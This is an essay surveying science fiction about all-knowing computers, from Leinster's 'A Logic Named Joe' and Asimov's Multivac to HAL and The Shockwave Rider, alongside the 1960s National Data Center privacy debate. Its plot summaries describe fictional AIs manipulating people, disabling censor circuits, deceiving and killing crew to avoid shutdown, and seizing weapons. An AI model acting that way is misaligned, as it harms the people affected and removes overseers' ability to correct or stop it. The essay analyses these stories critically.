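# Fiction about an all-knowing AI that cannot keep secrets and refuses to be controlled by governments

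## What these stories have in common and where they came from

Science fiction writers have repeatedly written about all-knowing computers since 1946, in magazine stories, novels, films and television series. These computers have access to nearly all the records or messages of the society around them. In many of these works, the computer also reveals what it knows or stops taking orders from the government that relies on it. None of these computers is literally omniscient. For example, the plot of Philip K. Dick's novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) depends on news that officials withhold from their computer.

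Three traits characterize these stories. The machine knows nearly everything, in the loose sense just given. It cannot or will not keep secrets, so people learn things that somebody wanted to hide from them. It also refuses government control, which can mean anything from seizing a country's missiles to declining to do a calculation. Few works have all three traits, as twelve examples from 1946 to 2025 show. "Partly" means that the trait holds only for some facts, people or orders.

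| Work | Knows nearly everything | Lets secrets out | Refuses government control | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Logic Named Joe", Murray Leinster (1946) | Yes | Yes | No | A home terminal answers any question from anyone, crimes included |
| "The Evitable Conflict", Isaac Asimov (1950) | Partly | No | Partly | Machines run the world economy and quietly sideline their opponents |
| "Sam Hall", Poul Anderson (1953) | Yes | No | No | A programmer forges entries in a dictatorship's records and starts a revolution |
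| "The Pacifist", Arthur C. Clarke (1957, in book form) | No | No | Yes | A military computer answers every military problem with an insult |
| "All the Troubles of the World", Isaac Asimov (1958) | Yes | Partly | Partly | A computer that holds every citizen's confidences arranges an attempt on itself |
| *Vulcan's Hammer*, Philip K. Dick (1960) | Partly | No | Yes | A governing computer works out that its keepers are hiding something |
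| *Colossus*, D. F. Jones (1966) | Yes | Partly | Yes | An American defence computer joins its Soviet counterpart and takes over |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, Robert A. Heinlein (1966) | Yes | Partly | Yes | The computer that runs a lunar colony opens its masters' files to rebels |
| *The Shockwave Rider*, John Brunner (1975) | Yes | Yes | Partly | A fugitive's program pours a nation's hidden records into public view |
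| *Golem XIV*, Stanisław Lem (1981) | No | No | Yes | A supercomputer meant for American strategists loses interest in war |
| *Person of Interest*, television series (2011–2016) | Yes | Partly | Yes | A surveillance system reads every feed and gives out one number at a time |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, film (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | A rogue program in the world's networks goes after the nuclear arsenals |

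None of the twelve stories clearly has every trait in the table. *The Shockwave Rider* comes closest, but the program that reveals the secrets was written by a man for that purpose and has no aims of its own. The traits probably don't all appear together because a machine that wants power over governments has good reason to keep what it knows secret, as the program in the 2025 film does. Telling everybody everything would give away its advantage. Joe, Leinster's talkative terminal, for example, has no quarrel with any government.

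### Real computers and Cold War secrecy

Stories about machine rulers predate electronic computers. The literary historian H. Bruce Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, calls E. M. Forster's novella "The Machine Stops" (1909) the first masterpiece of this kind. In it, one central machine makes all of Earth's decisions and meets nearly every bodily need. In the 1940s, readers began to see photographs of real computers.

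In February 1946 the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania showed the press ENIAC, an electronic computer that filled a large room and calculated the flight of artillery shells. The SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* entry credits ENIAC with getting science fiction writers interested in computers. Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" doesn't fit that account well, because it ran in the March 1946 issue of the magazine *Astounding* and he almost certainly wrote it before the public had heard of ENIAC. He also came closer to the future than the writers who followed, by imagining a screen and keyboard in every home, all linked together. Later authors, who knew about real computers, tended to imagine single machines the size of buildings, and one novel of 1959 still has packs of punched cards in the year 2044. The mistake about size was useful for plots, because a single giant computer can hold all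 of a society's records and gives people one thing to fight over.

The idea of asking a computer a plain question also appeared in newspapers. In press reports from November 1946, the mathematician Alan Turing expected that asking a machine a question would be as easy as asking a man (Oxford University Press, 2018). When a pilot model of his ACE computer later went on public show, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

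In 1951 the US Census Bureau, which counts the whole population, received a UNIVAC, one of the first computers sold commercially. On election night in 1952, the broadcaster CBS used a UNIVAC to forecast Eisenhower's landslide from early returns. Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955) extends this idea with a computer called Multivac that needs to question only one voter. Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) had already given political power to a computer called EPICAC XIV, a name that Franklin reads as a play on ENIAC and UNIVAC.

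Air defence provided a model for a computer that did more than answer questions. From 1958 the US Air Force brought into service SAGE, a chain of computer centres that received radar reports over telephone lines and guided fighters towards incoming bombers. SAGE had officers at its consoles, but the computer in *Colossus* works without them. Franklin links the later film *WarGames* (1983) to revelations about malfunctions and human errors at the underground computer of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command.

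Telephone lines also let people outside the building use the computer. The March issue of the trade magazine Computers and Automation (1962) advertised a Bell System service that sent business data by telephone. In the same years, engineers at MIT and elsewhere were developing time-sharing, which let many people at typewriter terminals use one computer at once. A shared computer stores its users' files together, and only its programming stops one user from reading another's.

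Meanwhile, the American government was making a great deal of information secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted data on nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produced it, and in 1951 President Truman extended the military's classification system to civilian departments. Under this system, officials see only the files their jobs require, and hardly anyone sees them all. A fictional computer that reads every file has no such limit, which makes it a danger to a government even while it obeys.

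The internet grew out of a US Defense Department network of 1969 and reached the general public in the 1990s. Nobody can shut down a program spread over a network by switching off a machine in one building, and writers changed their plots to reflect this, though Brunner had already done so in 1975. Films of the 1990s such as *The Net* (1995) and *Enemy of the State* (1998) used networked computers differently, as surveillance tools of what Franklin calls "the all-seeing bureaucratic state", with people firmly in charge of them.

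### Five kinds of machine

These stories have five archetypes, which differ in what the machine does with its knowledge. Joe is the model for the machine that answers anyone who asks, without the usual restrictions. It is otherwise close to an oracle, a machine whose only power is to answer questions. Colossus is the model for the machine that takes command, which typically begins as a weapon or the guardian of weapons and ends up giving its builders orders.

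The machine that governs people for their own good is milder in manner but often as powerful. Asimov is its chief advocate. According to the SF Encyclopedia, he consistently favoured machine-run societies from "The Evitable Conflict" onwards. Other authors more often wrote about revolutions against such a ruler, among them Francis G. Rayer in *Tomorrow Sometimes Comes* (1951), Dick in *Vulcan's Hammer* and Ira Levin in *This Perfect Day* (1970). Asimov replied to this tradition in 1975 with a satire, "The Life and Times of Multivac", in which he questions whether anybody needs or should want such a rebellion.

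Some machines don't want to rule but refuse to serve. Golem XIV is one. The computer in "The Pacifist" appears to be another, but its designer built the refusal into it with a censor circuit, a component that blocks certain tasks, so the defiance is really the designer's. The best-known example of the last archetype, the machine that sides with citizens against the state, is Mike, the lunar computer in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, who helps lead a revolution against an authoritarian Earth. These types can overlap, as with the Multivac of "All the Troubles of the World", which watches over people for their own good but also wants to stop.

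### What surveys of the genre found

Marcia Ascher's *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, published in *Computers and Automation* in December 1962, lists 28 works of fiction, from Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) to a story published that May. Six of the 28 had appeared in the same magazine. Ascher sorted the stories by theme but gave no counts. She found plenty of machines that turn on their makers in older fiction, but wrote that domination "no longer seems to be a major theme" in modern computer stories. She read most of these as reminders to people that creativity and decisions were their own responsibility. She included "Sam Hall" and "The Pacifist" in this group, along with a story in which a small omission in a program throws a whole railway into confusion.

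She also offered a partial explanation. Computers in fiction usually cannot move about, so robots were the natural successors to the rebellious machines of earlier decades. But in robot stories, Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, had strengthened the idea of the obedient servant. To show that the public was still somewhat nervous, she quoted a local newspaper editorial reassuring readers that "one can always pull out the plug".

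According to Franklin, fiction about computers that overthrow or exterminate humanity "flourished in the 1960s". His examples begin with *Colossus* (1966), which reached a wide audience as a film in 1970. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), American, Russian and Chinese war computers merge and kill everyone on Earth except five people. HAL, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, followed in 1968.

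Part of the problem was Ascher's sample, which she said was not all-inclusive. It omits "A Logic Named Joe", "The Evitable Conflict", *Tomorrow Sometimes Comes* and *Vulcan's Hammer*, all of which were already in print. A machine rules in the last three, so domination had not disappeared from fiction by 1962. It had shifted from the rampaging metal brain to the computer as government, and a reader looking for the first could easily miss the second. Her point about movement was weak because a computer that controls missiles does not need to walk. SAGE was already running, and the Cuban missile crisis had ended only weeks before her article appeared. Her point about the plug does not hold in Jones's novel, where the plug is out of reach.

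Ascher misjudged how often fictional computers would take over, but she was largely right that careless human instructions would be to blame. Franklin, for example, traces HAL's breakdown to a conflict between its logic and a lie that people had programmed into it. Few people outside fiction discussed the question of control in those years. *Should we be afraid of AI?* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a machine far cleverer than any human would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good found it curious that this point was so seldom made outside science fiction.

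*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) compared the decisions machines make in 824 works, 95 of them science books rather than stories, with the decisions human judges would want. Only 21.2% matched. This is a shaky estimate of how often fictional machines behave badly. The researchers had a language model recall the plots instead of processing the works themselves, and they admit that it got the motive of Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*, wrong. Human judges labelled answers to only 51 questions. The prompt also asked for works in which a machine makes an ethical or unethical decision, so quiet, obedient computers were unlikely to be included.

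Patricia Warrick's *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980) is the most substantial of the older studies. She took 225 works from 1930 to 1977, mostly short stories, and coded each for 33 features such as date, setting and what the computer is for. She named only a few of the features, so nobody can repeat the count. She based her argument instead on a division into closed, open and isolated systems, according to the publisher's description reprinted in xirdalium's *cybernetic science fiction*. An isolated story has only one or two characters and a single problem. A closed one shows a static society, usually a dystopia, and an open one shows a world that changes as people learn. Warrick preferred the open kind, where humans and machines can live together peacefully. Most of the governing and commanding machines in the table would fall among her closed systems, which she thought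 inferior. The SF Encyclopedia's *Warrick, Patricia S* entry calls the study impressively thorough and notes that it concentrates on Asimov, the writer friendliest to machine rule.

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope for a long life is paired with the fear of losing one's humanity, ease with obsolescence, gratification with alienation from other people, and dominance over others with an uprising by the machine. Whether people get the hope or the fear depends on whether they control the machine. The last pair fits *Colossus*, in which a state builds the machine for power over its enemies and then comes under its rule.

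Cave, Coughlan and Dihal point out in *Scary Robots* that these are patterns in English-language Western storytelling. They surveyed a representative panel of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about the eight hopes and fears. Some 44% had come across the idea that computers might become more powerful than people, 45% were concerned about it, and 30% thought it likely to come true, while 16% thought it unlikely. A quarter of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, which suggests that a bodiless computer reading the mail is not what people think of first. None of the eight hopes and fears is about a machine that gives secrets away, as Joe does in Leinster's 1946 story, where he causes nearly all his trouble by answering questions.

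## How the machine comes to know everything

Fictional computers get their knowledge from five main sources. In the stories of the 1950s, clerks enter every citizen's details in a central file, or an engineer gives the machine radio broadcasts and newspapers. Telephone lines, computer networks and cameras became common sources later. Leinster's Joe already has a network of home terminals in 1946, well before networks became common in these stories.

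### Clerks and the central file

The dictatorship in "Sam Hall" (1953) relies on a central file, but Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World* (1958) explains much more fully how such a file fills up. Its computer, Multivac, occupies Washington, D.C. as far as the suburbs and has branches in every town on Earth. A large staff of civil servants feeds it data. Every adult also updates a personal record once a year, and the first set of forms asks for secret deeds and innermost thoughts. An official warns new adults that lying is pointless, because false answers won't fit the pattern of the true ones. Anyone can ask Multivac for advice on a personal problem at a public booth, and the question goes into that person's file.

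Multivac uses these four billion sets of facts to predict what each person will probably do the next day. Every morning it lists the crimes it expects, with a probability for each, and officers step in beforehand. Bernard Gulliman, the politician in charge, hopes to be the first chairman to finish his year in office without a murder anywhere on Earth. His coordinator, Ali Othman, has kept one entry from him, a 12.3% probability of a crime worse than murder. The file points to Joseph Manners, a mild man in Baltimore.

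Othman has Manners watched and then confines him to his house, and the probability rises to 17.3%. Officers then arrest him, although the law forbids arresting anyone for merely planning a crime, and the probability reaches 22.4%. A psychic probe finds no sign of guilt. Then an officer mentions that Manners's younger son, Ben, has left the house. The forecast was about Ben, who is sixteen. Nobody under 18 has a separate file, so fathers report for their children and the details go into the fathers' files.

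Ben has meanwhile gone to a booth to ask how he can help his father. Multivac sends him to its own interior in Washington, gives him a false errand to tell the guards, and instructs him to pull a lever when a light turns red. Two men grab him before he can pull it. The lever would have burned out enough circuits to take a month to repair, and Gulliman believes that even a short breakdown would have brought down the government and the economy. Othman realises that Multivac chose the family because Ben looks exactly like a page who works there. It cast suspicion on the father so that his arrest would send the son to a booth. Othman then asks Multivac what it wants more than anything else, and it answers, "I want to die."

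Only a machine with everyone's file could have made this plan, since it had to match two boys' faces and predict what a loyal son would do. The plan also exploited a filing rule that every official knew but forgot to consider. It failed because Multivac could not avoid reporting threats to itself or recording the answer it gave Ben. Othman expects Multivac to learn to hide such things.

### Whether complete records can predict a crime

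Multivac gives officials probabilities, though Ben's older brother believes it doesn't make mistakes. On the day the story opens, their list has two murders, neither with a probability above 15%. If those probabilities are accurate, at least 85% of the people listed at such odds would not have committed the crime.

The difficulty is that murder is rare. Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 is planning one, and a test catches 99% of planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. The results for a population of four billion are as follows.

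| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a murder | 39,600 | 400 | 40,000 |
| Not planning one | 3,999,960 | 3,995,960,040 | 3,999,960,000 |
| Everyone | 4,039,560 | 3,995,960,440 | 4,000,000,000 |

Only 39,600 of the 4,039,560 people flagged are planners, or about 1%. The test is very accurate by ordinary standards, but there are so many innocent people that even a small error rate produces about 101 false alarms for every planner it flags. For half the flagged people to be planners, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

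Multivac does far better than that. It picks two names out of four billion, so even if both are wrong, it has wrongly flagged only one person in two billion. Asimov doesn't explain how it does this. More data could reduce the errors, but a forecaster also needs past murders to learn from, and there were only eight during the previous chairman's term. Preventing crimes also makes the forecasts harder to check, because when officers step in and no murder follows, nobody can tell whether they stopped a murderer or bothered an innocent person.

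The test can still be useful. In the example, a flag raises the chance that someone is planning a murder about a thousandfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 102, which might justify a simple, harmless response. Ben's mother remembers an earlier case in which the authorities telephoned a bank worker who was thinking of stealing $50,000 and told him to leave the money alone, which he did. Arresting everyone flagged would be much harder to justify, and in Joseph's case the arrest also made the predicted crime more likely.

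### "Eddie" and inference from open facts

Multivac knows people's secrets because they have to report them. The computer in *Eddie* (Riley, 1957) works out secrets by combining information that is not itself secret. Eddie is an "educatable computer" small enough to fit in the house trailer near Los Angeles where John O'Hara Smith, an engineer for a missile subcontractor, built it. It learns and makes deductions from whatever Smith gives it, including short-wave broadcasts from Moscow Radio.

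In August 1955 a bomb destroys the trailer and nearly kills Smith. The FBI finds copies of Eddie's memory tapes in a bank deposit box. The tapes include remarks about Soviet weapons and ways of hiding a nuclear test, and the FBI takes Smith for a spy. His employer adds to the suspicion. Smith had produced a design, actually Eddie's, for a part to steady the Atlas missile at least three months before anyone at the firm knew the Air Force would need one.

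When officials question Smith in hospital, he asks General David Sanders about the X-15, a real rocket plane then under development. In the story, a prototype disappeared over the Mojave Desert a week earlier, and the Air Force has kept the loss secret. Sanders can't think of a safe reply, and his silence confirms the loss. Nobody had leaked it to Smith. The computer, Eddie, could not have known of it either, because the bomb had wrecked it more than two weeks before the aircraft disappeared. Eddie had only reasoned that if someone could steal a missile over the Atlantic, stealing an X-15 over the desert would be much easier.

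After an intruder fires three shots into his hospital bed, Smith goes into hiding and offers the general a deal. If Sanders gives him a safe workplace and the money to rebuild Eddie, the computer will find the aircraft. Sanders agrees, and then learns that Eddie needs every fact about the X-15. He orders Smith out of the room because the files are classified, and reads them into the microphone for three hours. Over the next ten days Eddie scans reference works from libraries across California and all the newspapers published since the disappearance.

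The first results are no help. One is about the temperature of an aircraft's surface at high speed, another connects fuel cells with a prize for sweet potatoes, and a third is that the divorce rate in Bakersfield won't affect the missile programme. Sanders gives up and wants to break the computer up for scrap. Then Smith adjusts a circuit and telephones with a better answer. On the afternoon when the X-15 disappeared, a car ran into the back of a logging truck on Highway 395, about fifty miles from the base. The truck was carrying redwood logs north, towards the region where redwood grows, which nobody has an obvious reason to do. The X-15 was about the size of a redwood log, so the load could hide it. The FBI finds the driver, who leads agents to an abandoned sawmill where the men who hired him had taken the aircraft apart, photographed it and sunk it in the log pond.

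Officials usually classify documents one at a time, judging what harm each could do. No one would restrict a report of a road accident or a book about where redwoods grow. Smith complains that officials who declassify information never calculate all the ways an enemy might use it. The number of ways is finite, though he calls it infinite, and it grows quickly as documents are added. Someone who reviews 1,000 documents makes 1,000 decisions, but the documents form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. The reviewer also doesn't know what else the enemy has read. Smith makes this mistake himself when he publishes an article about Eddie in an engineering journal. He concludes that the bombers read it more carefully than the Air Force did.

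Eddie could not have found the X-15 from open facts alone. The accident matters only to someone who knows that an object of a certain size disappeared nearby that afternoon, and that information is in the general's files. The general therefore has to give Eddie his secrets to get an answer, and afterwards the computer has both the secrets and everything it worked out from them. The Atlas part and the guess about the theft are better examples of inference from open facts, because Eddie produced both without the general's files.

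Riley makes the search easier than it would be in real life, because the thieves happen to have an accident and Eddie happens to be right about the truck. A machine that compares every fact with every other will find many connections, most of them worthless, like the one involving sweet potatoes. Investigators with thousands of odd trucks to check would have the same trouble with false alarms as Multivac's officers.

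Sanders worries that Smith might leave with what he and Eddie know about the aircraft. The FBI agent points out that Eddie presumably belongs to the Air Force now, and Smith later takes a government research job in Washington. The Air Force also seems to have taken Eddie's advice to booby-trap its missiles, since at the end a ship reports wreckage with Russian markings after a missile test. Eddie never refuses an order, and the government protects its secrets by taking possession of the machine that can deduce them.

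### The National Data Center debate

Less than a decade after these two stories, the United States considered building something like a central file. *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013) traces the idea to a committee of economists under Richard Ruggles of Yale, which in April 1965 asked for a national centre where researchers could use the government's statistics. The committee had found 600 major sets of data in 20 agencies, on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the Bureau of the Budget, supported the plan that December, but thought linking the records mattered more than putting all the tapes in one place. He estimated that a first collection of 9,000 tapes would cost about $260,000, according to Chartrand's *The Federal Data Center* (1968), a Library of Congress report. More than half of the tapes suggested for the start came from the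 tax authorities.

Dunn wanted to link records for much the same reason that Smith gives Eddie newspapers, because facts from separate places can explain one another. He wanted to study the economy rather than particular people. But a computer can link a person's tax return to their census form only if it can tell that both belong to the same person. A centre that published only totals might still need to identify individuals in its records.

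Congress held four hearings on the matter in 1966 and 1967. According to *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022), speakers mostly saw the state as the threat, with computers adding to its power. At the House hearings in July 1966, supporters could not explain how their centre would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. Cornelius Gallagher, the congressman who chaired them, accepted that supporters didn't intend to compile dossiers, but worried about what an innocent centre might become as officials kept adding information. Time reported that he and others saw it as a "computerized fact vampire". A North Carolina newspaper predicted, under the headline "An All-Knowing Computer", that the machine would eventually hold every citizen's school grades, personality traits, police record and credit rating. The forms people fill in for Multivac cover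 little more than this, apart from their innermost thoughts.

Kraus reports that Gallagher later listed five dangers: errors in the data, distortions from technical faults, misuse by staff, misuse by people with remote access, and broken promises of confidentiality. The list did not include a computer with aims of its own, and newspapers compared the plan to Orwell's Big Brother, who stands for a human government. Government Executive's *When the Government Wanted a Database of Everyone's IQ* (2014) recalls that Arthur Miller, in a 1967 cover story for The Atlantic, worried about mistakes even more than abuse. Joseph Manners was jailed by mistake, because of a forecast about his son.

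The supporters' answers were reasonable but late. Dunn said that a statistical system produces figures about groups and would be a poor tool for spying on individuals. Ruggles argued that a single centre could protect privacy better than agencies that were already abusing their files. A Senate survey found more than three billion records on individuals in those agencies, some with no effective protection. The Census Bureau also thought the records and computers of 1967 made it impossible to match most of the government's statistical files. The critics were largely right about where the plan could lead, but nobody could then have built the all-knowing computer they feared.

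The Bureau of the Budget responded by shrinking the plan. According to Chartrand, by August 1967 it was promising that the centre would hold only a sample of people and firms, and no investigators' files. A sample would have protected most people from a machine like Multivac, which could not forecast the actions of someone missing from its records. The Census Bureau also removed detailed locations from census samples, but this was a weaker safeguard. Ruggles's committee believed that nobody could then trace a person in a sample, though a computer like Eddie might still do it by comparing the remaining details with newspapers and other public records.

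The plan had stalled by 1968, and *Americans on File*, a newspaper report from that year, names Gallagher as the biggest reason. The government had stopped working on the plan by 1970. Kraus connects the dispute with the Privacy Act of 1974, a federal law on how agencies handle personal records. But a writer in the magazine *Look* had pointed out in 1968 that agencies could match one another's files anyway, so the country already had a data centre in practice.

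### Telephone lines, networks and cameras

Writers also did without the central file. Heinlein's Mike, in 1966, runs the telephones of a lunar colony and can hear people's plans as they discuss them, while Multivac has to wait for a form or a question at a booth. In *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), government and business records are spread over a national network, and someone with the right code can read or change them by telephone from almost anywhere. In a trilogy that Robert J. Sawyer began in 2009, Webmind comes to life on the World Wide Web and can read people's e-mail. From e-mail, a machine can work out who knows whom and learn what people tell their friends but would leave off a government form.

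Cameras let a machine learn about people who write nothing down. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL reads two astronauts' lips through a window and discovers that they are planning to disconnect it. HAL's cameras cover one spaceship, but the computer in *Eagle Eye* (2008), a film loosely based on Asimov's story, follows people across the United States through cameras and telephones. The machine in *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) combines camera pictures with calls and e-mail, so it can connect a face in the street with a name and a conversation.

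But better surveillance might not have helped Othman. An officer at the back door saw Ben leave, checked his papers and let him go, because nobody had told the officer to hold anyone except the father.

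## Why the machine cannot keep secrets

Multivac fails to hide its plot because it has to report every threat, including its own. Other fictional machines reveal secrets for different reasons. Leinster's Joe answers anyone who asks. HAL, built to report accurately, breaks down in *2001* when officials order it to hide something. In Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider*, a fugitive writes a program to publish what governments and firms have hidden.

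### Joe answers everybody

The narrator of Murray Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946) repairs home terminals called "logics". Each logic connects to the "tank", a big building full of recorded facts and old broadcasts, which is linked to other tanks all over the country. People use their logics to watch programmes, make video calls, look up share prices, keep accounts and do the children's homework. When censor circuits block a request, the screen shows "Public Policy Forbids This Service."

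Joe is an ordinary logic except for a manufacturing quirk too small for the factory's gauges to detect, so he passes the usual tests and goes to the Korlanovitch family, who leave him switched on when they go out one Sunday. Joe apparently explores the tank and finds that logics could do much more than people ask of them. The narrator insists that Joe only wants to do his job well, and that he isn't vicious and doesn't want to replace humanity. Joe therefore closes some of the tank's relays, which connect questions with stored facts, and every logic begins offering to tell people how to do whatever they want. He also disables the censor circuits because they interfere with this service.

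The repairmen see the new offer while they are playing cards. One of them asks, as a joke, how to get rid of his wife. The screen asks whether she is blonde or brunette, then names a poison that kills only blonde women and adds that he probably won't be a suspect. A drunk asks how to hide his drinking from his wife, learns of a shampoo that sobers him up, and makes a fortune by patenting the idea. A fourteen-year-old boy gets a design for a counterfeiting machine. Over the next 24 hours the town has 54 more robberies than usual, all perfectly planned. At seven in the evening Mr Korlanovitch switches Joe off and the service stops everywhere, but nobody connects the two.

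On Monday the children switch Joe on again. Wives ask whether their husbands are faithful, and burglars ask for better tools. A researcher gets the answer to an electronics problem that his firm has worked on for thirty years. Then Laurine, an old girlfriend of the narrator's, asks her hotel's logic how to find him. His number is unlisted, so the tank has no record of it. To answer her question, Joe makes the logics ask all their users for their names, and the whole town loses its privacy as a result. He presents the change as a free secretarial service. As a demonstration, the screen shows the narrator's wife her age, the state of her accounts at every shop, her husband's wages and arrests, and the fact that she once left him for three weeks. Anyone else can get the same information about her, and she can get it about the neighbours by entering their names.

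Joe works out most of his dangerous answers by combining stored facts, as the computer in "Eddie" does. The engineers shut off the facts about high explosives and are trying to do the same for murder, but Joe's recipe for killing a wife depends on an ingredient of green shoe polish, which they would have no obvious reason to block.

When the narrator tells an engineer to shut down the tank, the man laughs. For years the tank has done the computing for every business office. It also distributes 94% of all broadcasts, provides the news and the plane schedules, and keeps the record of every business agreement. Without it, people would return to "a kind of civilization we have forgotten how to run". The tank has an off switch and it would probably work, but nobody can afford to use it. (The engineer has a private worry too, since his wife may find out that he earns thirty credits a week more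 than he has told her.)

The narrator realises that only a logic could have closed those relays. He goes to a coin-operated logic in a restaurant and asks whether somebody could modify a logic to do long-term planning beyond the power of human brains. It answers that the change would be microscopic and has happened once, by accident. He asks how to get the one that can do "this highly necessary work", and it gives him the Korlanovitches' address, because logics can't lie. He tells a child at the door that the family's logic is about to break down, leaves a spare in its place and takes Joe home. He keeps Joe in the cellar because the factory might reuse the faulty part, but he is still tempted to switch him on long enough to ask how to avoid growing old.

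The narrator wins because he can lie and the machine cannot. He pretends to admire Joe's work, and Joe cannot tell what he really wants. This makes Joe easy to catch, but it also lets the "Superior Man gang" exploit him by asking what weapons would let them take over. Only luck prevents some of the disasters in the story. A retired preacher gets plans for a transmitter that would remove sexual desire from the human race, and he is stopped only because he tries to raise the money himself instead of asking his logic how to do it.

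The Computer History Museum presents the story as a lucky guess that was more far-sighted than most. The story's guess about people was at least as good as its guess about technology, because the questions people ask the machine are nearly all about money, sex, revenge and the neighbours.

### HAL and the order to conceal

Unlike Joe, HAL keeps its secret for the whole voyage, and the strain damages it. Arthur C. Clarke wrote the novel *2001* while he and Stanley Kubrick were developing the film, and he recalls in his 1982 sequel, *2010*, that each influenced the other. The novel and the film both came out in 1968, but only the novel explains HAL's behaviour.

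The spaceship Discovery carries David Bowman and Frank Poole, who are awake, and three colleagues in hibernation. HAL runs the ship and knows the real purpose of the mission, which is to follow up the discovery of an alien object on the Moon. Shmoop's *Need to Know*, a study guide to the novel, explains that officials have kept this from Bowman and Poole for fear that their manner might give it away when they talk to Earth. HAL therefore has to hide the most important fact about the mission, throughout the voyage, from two people who rely on it for information.

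In Clarke's *2001*, the trouble starts with a part about the size of a postcard that keeps the ship's antenna pointing at Earth. HAL predicts that it will fail. Poole goes outside and replaces it, but the old part works perfectly, even when he and Bowman test it at twice its normal load. Two computers of HAL's model on Earth indicate that HAL has made a mistake. HAL then predicts that the replacement will fail too, and when Bowman questions this, HAL answers, "I am incapable of making an error." The chief programmer on Earth diagnoses a "programming conflict" and starts to tell the astronauts how to disconnect HAL. At that moment the antenna swings away from Earth and cuts him off. HAL announces that the part has failed, and the two men apologise.

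Clarke then describes a conflict "between truth, and concealment of truth" that has been slowly destroying HAL's integrity, in a passage quoted in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). HAL has begun to make mistakes but would deny it, like a neurotic who can't see his own symptoms. Clarke also gives HAL a sense of wrongness that in a human being "would have been called guilt", in a line reproduced in LitCharts' *2001*.

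HAL kills Poole during his next trip outside. Bowman decides to wake the hibernating crew and asks for manual control of the process, but HAL refuses. In the novel, HAL then lets the air out of the ship, killing the sleeping crew, while Bowman reaches an emergency shelter with its own oxygen and a spacesuit. In the film, HAL locks Bowman out while he is in a small craft trying to recover Poole's body, and turns off the sleeping crew's life support.

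Clarke gave two different explanations for the murders. In *2010*, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, restarts the computer and finds a contradiction in its instructions. HAL's basic purpose was to process information accurately and conceal nothing, and the order to keep the alien object secret conflicted with this whenever HAL spoke to Bowman or Poole. Killing them removed the conflict, because with nobody on board to inform, HAL could obey the order without deceiving anyone. The logic is sound if only these two instructions are considered, since neither requires the crew to be alive.

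Clarke's 1968 account was more complicated. In LitCharts' summary of the novel, HAL might have endured the conflict if nobody had threatened to disconnect it, which it regards as death. Secrecy causes HAL's mistakes, the mistakes lead to the threat, and HAL kills in self-defence. This version explains the deaths better, because the three sleepers in the novel already know the secret. HAL doesn't have to lie to them, but once awake they could help Bowman switch it off.

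Kubrick never explains any of this on screen. Viewers see a false fault report, hear HAL tell Bowman that it suspects there are "some extremely odd things about this mission", and learn near the end that HAL knew the mission's purpose all along. They can work out the conflict from these clues, or just as reasonably conclude that HAL made an ordinary mistake and killed to avoid being switched off.

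Dennett asks whether such a machine could be guilty of murder, and part of his answer bears on secrets. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that won a game against the world champion in 1996, cannot cheat because it cannot conceive of cheating. HAL, unlike Deep Blue, has beliefs about its own beliefs, which in Dennett's view gives it the opportunity to deceive itself and others. He places HAL's assurance to Bowman that it is enthusiastic about the mission somewhere between sincerity and a desperate ploy. If he is right, the officials who wanted a computer that could keep a secret through months of conversation necessarily got one that could also lie for reasons of its own.

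In the film, Bowman does manage to shut HAL down. He gets back into the ship through an emergency airlock without a helmet, climbs into the compartment that holds HAL's memory and removes the modules one at a time. HAL tells him that it is afraid. As its mind fails, it returns to its earliest memories, recites the date it became operational and sings "Daisy Bell", which a real IBM computer had performed in 1961. A recorded briefing then starts to play, and Bowman finally learns the mission's purpose.

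This disconnection is possible because the ship can manage without HAL's mind. Bowman and Poole had planned to cut off HAL's higher functions while leaving the automatic systems running, and computers on Earth were supposed to take over the rest. Leinster's engineers could not shut down the tank because it did everything and nobody remembered how to live without it.

Clarke's remedy in the sequel, *2010*, is to tell HAL the truth. To save themselves, a second crew must leave the computer behind to be destroyed. In the novel they are open with HAL from the beginning, but in the 1984 film they first lie to it about the danger. In both versions HAL learns that it is likely to be destroyed and helps them escape.

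### A program written to publish

The program in *The Shockwave Rider* has no mind, so it cannot feel guilty about a secret or want to be helpful, and nobody can argue with it. Nick Haflinger, the character who wrote it, grew up in Tarnover, a secret government centre that trains gifted children. He ran away and has lived under a series of false identities, which he creates with a stolen code for the national data network.

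In Brunner's America, officials and large firms can look up almost anything about a citizen, while citizens can't find out what is in their own files or what officials are doing. Government agents catch Haflinger and question him at length, but he wins over one of his interrogators and escapes.

He then releases a "tapeworm", a program that spreads through the network and opens its hidden records to everyone. Among the things people learn about are bribes from companies, crimes by senior officials and secret genetic experiments that produced disabled children. The government can't delete the worm, because when somebody removes one segment, the program replaces it with a copy from elsewhere. Only dismantling the network would stop it, and the government needs the network to govern. Leinster's engineers got into this position by accident, but Haflinger planned it. (Engineers at Xerox later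 borrowed Brunner's word for real programs that ran across several computers at once.)

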